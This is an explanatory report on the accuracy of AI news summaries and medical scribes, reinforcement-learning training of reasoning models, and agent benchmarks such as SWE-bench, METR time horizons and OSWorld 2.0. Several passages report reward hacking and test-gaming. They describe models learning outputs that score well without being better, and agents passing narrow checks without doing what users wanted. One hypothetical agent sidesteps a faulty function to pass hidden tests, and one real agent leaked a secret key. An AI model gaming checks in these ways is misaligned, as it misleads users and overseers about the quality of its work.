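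The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then ran a larger test. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found a significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

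These figures reflect the choice of sources as well as the quality of summarising. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The main fault was the choice of source. Perplexity had a suitable BBC article about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham but made a summarising error, changing the wording of a union leader's quotation while keeping the quotation marks. Across all the assistants, 12% of the answers containing direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations.

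Some mistakes suggest that an assistant had not compared one part of its answer with another. When asked who the pope was, Copilot named Francis and also gave the date of his death. The correct answer was Leo XIV, but a careful reader would have seen that something was wrong even without knowing this.

In the BBC's own results, the assistants' answers improved between the two tests. The share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The later figures come from only 237 answers, and the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times and its accuracy did not improve, so the comparison shows little about newer OpenAI models. The broadcasters also compete with the assistants for readers, and their prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material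 where possible.

Results from 2026 are mixed. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, describes a Polish replication, presented in January, that had similar results. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found a factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. But Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. These tests used different questions and standards, so they cannot show whether assistants improved during the year. Rejecting a known falsehood may also be easier than getting every detail of an election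 right.

### Notes from recorded consultations

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which record and transcribe a consultation, then draft a clinical note. The draft can repeat speech recognition errors, and the model may leave out a symptom or include something irrelevant.

Researchers have tested AI scribes in randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to three groups, two of which each used a different scribe. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* also reports possible benefits for doctors' well-being, but notes that the trial was short and took place at one academic medical centre.

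A second trial ran in Wisconsin from August 2024 to March 2025. AI scribes saved each practitioner 30 minutes of documentation a day and made notes more accurate for billing diagnoses, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. The medical site Consultant360 reports that practitioners were also less exhausted and that the accuracy and quality of the notes did not decline.

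A direct comparison of notes in 2026 was less favourable to AI scribes. RT Magazine reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the clinicians' notes scored higher for every visit. The scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). TechTarget reports that the scribes were less consistent than the clinicians when recordings included background noise, speech through face masks or non-native speakers of English.

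This was not a randomised trial, and five visits are a small sample. Clinicians in a study may also write better notes than they do at the end of a working day. But the results are compatible with those of the trials, because in ordinary practice a clinician can correct the scribe's draft before signing it. A draft worse than the clinician's own note can still save time if the clinician remembers the visit well enough to notice what is missing.

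## How reasoning models are trained, with DeepSeek-R1 as the example

Developers train reasoning models, and now agents too, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model is rewarded when its output passes an automatic check, such as a comparison of its answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. The method needs tasks that a program can check, and a program cannot reliably judge whether a summary is good. This training has greatly raised scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

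### From prompts to training

In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more problems when they wrote out intermediate steps. They could get a model to do this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt or by adding "Let's think step by step". Neither method changed the network. Developers also trained models on worked solutions, but according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company's account of its model, solutions written by people are costly to collect, often leave out checks and second thoughts, and tie the model to methods that people already use.

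OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning but did not publish the details. DeepSeek published its procedure in January 2025, and most of the experiments described below use the same algorithm or a close variant.

### Sixteen answers to each question

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, starting from a pretrained model that had not yet been trained on sample conversations. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with a chain of thought followed by a final answer. A program scored the responses by fixed rules. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. It also rewarded responses that put the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

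Training then reinforces the responses that score above the average for their group. The strength of the reinforcement, called the advantage, is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the response's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct responses more probable and those of the wrong responses less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The reward for using the markers makes no difference if all 16 responses use them, because it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount. DeepSeek also limited the size of each update and penalised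 the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

A correct response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are correct. If one response in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, but if 15 are correct, each gets +0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The reward doesn't check the reasoning steps. A response that reached the right prime factor of 91 despite a false division would still get the full reward, and training would then make the false step more probable along with the rest. DeepSeek chose not to have another neural network grade the reasoning because a model in training tends to find outputs that get high grades without being better, which researchers call reward hacking.

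DeepSeek tested R1-Zero during training on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model's average score on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are higher than the average human competitor's score.

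R1-Zero's responses also grew longer, and it began to write "wait" and go back over earlier steps. DeepSeek presents this as behaviour the model developed without being shown. But the model's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek noticed that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have been using a way of writing it had already seen, only more often.

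### Turning R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a model for the public, DeepSeek alternated training on examples with reinforcement learning. The table shows two scores across the stages. One of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies over another model's when both answer ordinary requests.

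| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Examples of reasoning and other writing | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

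The finished R1 was much more pleasant to use than R1-Zero but barely better on the AIME, and it did worse on a Chinese math olympiad, scoring 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language had slightly lowered its accuracy. DeepSeek used neural networks to grade responses to general requests, where no rule can identify the right answer. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking.

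### What pass@k measures

A score such as 77.9% says how often a single attempt succeeds. To find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, on that problem. For a benchmark, researchers average pass@k over all the problems.

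Training can therefore raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. For example, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

### The case that training adds no new ability

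*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models from the Qwen and LLaMA families with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and image interpretation. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

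A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer. A program that picked AIME answers at random would be correct at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the steps behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had a valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, so luck does not explain most of its successes, though six problems is a very small sample.

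The base models also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, did extend that range.

The advantage formula suggests why. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems just beyond its ability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that covers both sides of the dispute, reports a formal version of the argument that no algorithm of this type can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answers.

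However, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text. In these experiments, "cannot solve" therefore means "did not solve in the attempts allowed". A model that solves a problem about 1% of the time could still fail 256 times in a row.

### Longer training and partial credit

One reply is that the models in these comparisons had too little training on too narrow a range of problems. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The training skipped questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles.

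Wu and colleagues compared two versions of this model with its starting model, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each question. The later version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, the starting model was right 12% of the time and the earlier trained version 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every question. In a few kinds of puzzle, the trained model did better at every number of attempts tested. Longer training therefore added some ability, but the model lost more than it gained. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions by distillation, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

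*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer gain. The researchers adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns they carry. A typical task is to accept every robot whose pattern contains a given sequence of colours. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model's training data could not have included solutions written in it. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

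Rewarding only perfect programs did not improve the model, because every reward was zero. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. A program that passed 12 of 20 cases would earn 0.6 while one that passed none would earn 0, so their advantages would differ from zero. After this warm-up the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. The researchers then went back to rewarding only perfect programs, and the success rate barely changed for about 450 steps. It then rose suddenly and ended near 100%.

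This is hard to describe as making an existing skill more reliable, although the model must have had the simpler skills it built the solution from. It also shows that the formal argument depends on the kind of reward, since partial credit lets the model learn before its first complete success. To test how far such learning carries over, Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models handled harder versions and combinations of skills they had learned separately, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

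### Counting only solutions with valid steps

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes pass@k for giving credit for a correct answer however the model reached it. The paper introduces CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the chain of thought to be valid and complete. Another model checked each chain several times, and the researchers confirmed some of its results on the hardest problems by hand.

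A 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended, which rules out contamination. The difference was less clear on two easier problem sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. The result also depends on the checker, a small reasoning model that may have graded chains of thought more leniently when their style resembled its own.

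Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer, without checking the steps, could favour valid reasoning. Suppose that 30% of a model's chains are valid, and that valid chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Valid chains have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.41) / 0.49 = +1.0, and flawed chains (0.2 − 0.41) / 0.49 = −0.43, so training makes valid chains more common.

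This works only if valid chains are more likely to give the right answer. Where a shortcut succeeds more often than careful work, training reinforces the shortcut by the same arithmetic, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Any flawed chain that happens to end in the right answer also receives a positive advantage. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of those correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

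### What experiments in 2026 found

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training. A 7-billion-parameter model learned, mostly early in training, to solve some problems that its base version had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Most of the harm occurred in the later stages. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

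The researchers blame continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is practically 100%, and further practice only narrows the range of solutions it tries. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model only on problems that it had failed eight times out of eight. They penalized each wrong answer instead of comparing it with the group average, so the model could still learn to avoid failed approaches. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A refined version of the method scored 63.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% after standard training. The competition has only 30 problems, so these scores mean 19, 16 and 14 correct answers. On three larger benchmarks, the method only matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point.

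Larger gains came from adding a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems at the edge of each model's ability, then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them before returning to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas standard training had lowered it by half a point. Training on a teacher's solutions is distillation on a small scale, so this result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that new methods can come from a teacher. It does not show that reinforcement learning alone would have found those methods.

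Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the words that make a trained model better. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing these tokens, at only about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%.

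The other 96% of the tokens came from the base model, so it could already carry out most of the steps. It lacked a tendency to make certain choices at the right moments. In one problem, the base model counted two families of solutions but missed their overlap, while the trained model checked for it. Inserting "Wait" according to fixed rules did not bring the same benefit, so the improvement depends on what the model does at those points, not just on pausing. Replacing a few tokens can have a large effect because each one changes everything that follows. The mixed solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

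The two sides are closer than they were in 2025. Standard training mostly makes a model reliable on problems that it could already solve occasionally. It can also teach the model to solve new problems, especially when partial credit or a teacher gives it something to learn from when every attempt fails. The greater reliability is valuable because someone with 100 different answers and no way to check them cannot pick out the right one. These experiments used models with at most about 32 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion, so they don't show what much longer training does for the largest models.

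### From mathematics to everyday inference

Skill at mathematics does not guarantee good judgement about ordinary arguments, because formal logic and everyday reasoning sometimes disagree. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, wrote 200 short arguments following ten patterns, with help from a language model, and asked other models whether each conclusion followed. The patterns fall into four groups:

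| Example | Acceptable in everyday reasoning | Valid in formal logic |
|---|---|---|
| If it snows, the school closes. It is snowing. So the school is closed. | Yes | Yes |
| You may have tea or coffee. So you may have tea. | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Spain. So if Paris is in Spain, cats can fly. | No | Yes |
| It is windy. So it is windy and cold. | No | No |

The third example is valid because standard logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false.

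The four reasoning models were nearly perfect when the two standards agreed. When the standards differed, the models tended to follow formal logic, and they almost never gave the everyday answer on arguments like the one about Paris. Ordinary models told to reason step by step often did better, including two that shared base models with reasoning models in the test. But every model gave the everyday answer less than half the time on the Paris pattern and two others, so the problem is not limited to reasoning models.

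Many of the "wrong" answers were logically correct. One reasoning model translated such an argument into symbols, correctly showed that the conclusion followed and answered yes. The question did not specify a standard, so choosing the formal one may not have been a mistake. Ozeki and colleagues therefore repeated the test and told the models to judge by plausibility, relevance and common sense. All the models moved towards the everyday answers, but two reasoning models from OpenAI still gave the formal answer about as often as the everyday one. This suggests that they have a lasting habit of applying formal logic and did not just misunderstand the question.

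Training on mathematics may have taught reasoning models to prefer the formal reading, since that reading is nearly always correct in mathematics. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the paired models also differed in other parts of their later training. Specialists in logic chose the test arguments, so the results do not show how often reasoning models would disagree with ordinary speakers in conversation.

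## Agents that write software and use computers

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a program or clicking a button, and reads the result. This lets it try something else when its first attempt fails, whereas a chatbot without tools has to get its answer right in one go. By early 2026 agents were finishing some software tasks that would take a skilled person a working day. Their work passes automatic tests more often than it satisfies the people who use it.

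### The loop, and one bug fix

The model in an agent still only writes text. A surrounding program, known as a harness or scaffold, gives the model a record of everything so far, and the model writes an action. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and repeats the process until the model writes that it has finished or runs out of tokens or time.

Suppose someone reports that a program for finding a number's smallest prime factor returns 49 when given 49. The agent might start by searching the project's files for the function responsible. The harness returns the code, which tries the divisors 2, 3, 4 and so on as long as the divisor's square is less than the number. The agent runs the function on 49 and gets 49, which confirms the report. The function stops before trying 7 because 7 squared is not less than 49. The agent changes "less than" to "less than or equal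 to", runs the function again and gets 7. Finally, it runs the project's existing tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

This fits Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning as search, since the next action and the decision to stop depend on earlier results. But part of the search happens outside the model, because the computer calculated the function's output for 49.

### SWE-bench

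SWE-bench, a benchmark released in October 2023, consists of 2,294 real issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of an issue and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. Its fix must pass tests it has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the human fix, and others already passed and must continue to pass. In the example above, hidden tests might check that the function returns 7 for 49, 11 for 121 and 7 for 91. A fix that added a special rule for the number 49 would fail on 121.

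The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the issues. It did not run in a loop, so it had to write each fix in a single attempt after reading some of the project's files. In 2024 a harness called SWE-agent raised GPT-4's score from about 1% to about 12% by letting the model search files, edit them and run code.

Most later scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that programmers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. The best score was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August, according to a reader's comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In November Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rise from 2% therefore comes from better models, better harnesses and a cleaner set of issues.

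By then the benchmark could no longer separate the best models well. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that many of the issues models still failed had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, a sign that their training data had included them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that includes some private code. Companies also report scores on newer benchmarks such as FrontierSWE v2, where Anthropic reports 69.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.3% for the earlier Opus 5.5, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

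### Measuring tasks in human time

A percentage on one benchmark cannot be compared with a percentage on the next. The research organisation METR wanted a measure that would stay useful for longer, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced one with a set of 170 tasks. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and uses the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent takes, which is usually several times less than a person takes.

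The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(s × d)), where d = log₂(task length / time horizon).

Here d is the number of doublings from the horizon to the task's length, and s is the slope. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so d is −2 and the model succeeds 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)) = 77% of the time. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so d is 2 and the model succeeds 23% of the time.

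The same model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 18 seconds. GPT-5 had a similar gap when METR first measured it, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo reports. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no horizon at 99%, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

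The 50% horizons below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in METR's first measurement, mainly because METR has since changed its tasks.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
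| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days from 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. By then it had enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Plausible values for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore range from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

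Outside researchers have checked METR's method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026; a pseudonym) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, and counting the people who tried a task and failed made them 28% to 47% longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 less impressive than it looks on METR's chart, and the growth since then more impressive.

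### From METR's tasks to ordinary work

A model with a 12-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person 12 hours. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with complete instructions, and a program can score the results. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of other differences from real work: the tasks involve no other people or agents, they seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. The people METR timed were also new to the projects, so someone who knew the code might finish a two-hour task much faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other activities, including self-driving and computer use. The horizons there also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly.

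The November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), included tasks that require more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did, however, rate Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas the models of a year earlier had been clearly below it.

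Companies have also begun to publish figures on their own use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work can look finished and still need substantial correction.

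The commentator Ramez Naam thinks these figures refute the forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while projections from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because METR timed newcomers and an expert can be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold correction would leave a three- or fourfold gap. Epoch AI got a similar result on a smaller scale when it tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

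### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review fixes that agents had written for SWE-bench. They rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests, often because the code was poor or didn't follow the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Maintainers can be strict with human programmers too, so METR also had them review fixes that people had written. The result shows that SWE-bench scores overstate how much code is ready to use. But unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, and they might have been able to make the rejected fixes acceptable.

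In the factor program, for example, an agent could leave the faulty function in place, write a second one that works and make the program call that instead. The program would pass every hidden test, but the project would now have two functions for the same purpose, and a later programmer might use the faulty one.

Tests also cannot show whether an agent saves its user any time. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, a slowdown that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports.

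That result is now out of date. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The true saving was probably larger, because many developers had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. As the tools become more useful, it gets harder to recruit people for a trial that sometimes forbids their use. METR has therefore also tried to estimate time savings from transcripts of agents' work, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

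Results on more open-ended work are mixed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 a run to improve an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. People take roughly 16 hours to gain each percentage point. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal.

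### Office work in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in ordinary computer programs. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld, on which the best agents score about 80%. In one task, the agent must file an expenses claim by following a written guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank charges and getting the employee's personal details from an earlier claim. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user (played by another model).

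Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent gets partial credit for the checkpoints it meets, but finishes the task only if it meets them all. The table gives results for five models at their highest reasoning settings. The first three could take several actions at a time.

| Model | Tasks finished | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
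| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |

GPT-5.5 got as much partial credit as Opus 4.7 with a quarter of the tokens, but finished fewer tasks. The two models finished between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models compared by task length finished any that take more than 163 minutes.

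Later models seem to do much better. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, according to TecAdmin. The benchmark's version has changed, and the score would mean less if it included partial credit for unfinished tasks. But 89.3% would be a large improvement on either of Opus 4.8's scores in June, so the low completion rates describe the agents of mid-2026 better than those at the end of the year.

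### Why long tasks fail

Even a small error rate adds up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete 74% (0.99³⁰) of tasks with 30 steps, which is about the average number in the original OSWorld. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps in OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. An agent with the same 99% accuracy would complete 4% (0.99³¹⁸) of tasks that long.

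Random slips cannot be the whole explanation, however. If they were, an agent would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at nearly every task of a given length. METR reports that GPT-5 had such mixed results on only about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on another third and failed every time on the rest. Some tasks must therefore require something the model lacks, and running it again does not help.

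Agents in OSWorld 2.0 often failed because they lost track of hidden state, meaning facts about the task that the instructions leave out or that change during the work. They had trouble inferring unstated facts, following many items at once and deciding between conflicting records. They clicked buttons and wrote code well enough, but they lost sight of constraints, missed messages and guessed when they should have asked. One such mistake can make an agent fail several checkpoints. For example, an agent that misses the new email about the expenses claim may fill in every later box neatly and still submit the wrong claim.

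Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with *MCP-Atlas*, a benchmark of tool use. They gave 20 models 1,000 questions that could be answered by calling real services such as web search, maps and databases. The best model passed 82.2% of the questions. An automatic diagnosis of about 6,900 failures attributed 63.3% to misunderstanding the task, stopping too early, combining the results wrongly or similar faults, and the rest to the tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped too early in 43% of its failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 4% of theirs, but they more often drew the wrong answer from the right evidence.

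Narrow tests let more unacceptable work pass. OSWorld 2.0 describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A check that looks only at the places along the route would also accept driving directions. In another case, an agent uploaded a project to a website as instructed, but published a secret access key along with it. Reinforcement learning based on such checks can therefore teach a model to pass the test without doing the rest of what the user wanted.

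### How much the surrounding software contributes

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, attributes much of the recent progress to the software around the models, including code interpreters, verification and harnesses. He argues that METR's chart is not evidence that making models larger will keep working. SWE-agent supports part of his argument, since it raised GPT-4's score about tenfold without changing the model.

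Once an agent has a reasonable harness, switching to another usually makes a smaller difference. METR moved its tests from one system to another in January 2026 and ran three models on its new tasks in both. Their time horizons hardly changed; o3's was 116 minutes in the old system and 119 in the new. Letting Opus 4.7 take several actions at a time raised its completion rate in OSWorld 2.0 from 13.9% to 18.2%. Bandi and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and tools, and pass rates still ranged from 40.2% to 82.2%. Most of that difference must come from the models, including their training in how to use tools. o3 Pro, a strong reasoning model, scored only 44.5%, and in 40% of its failures it had called no tools.

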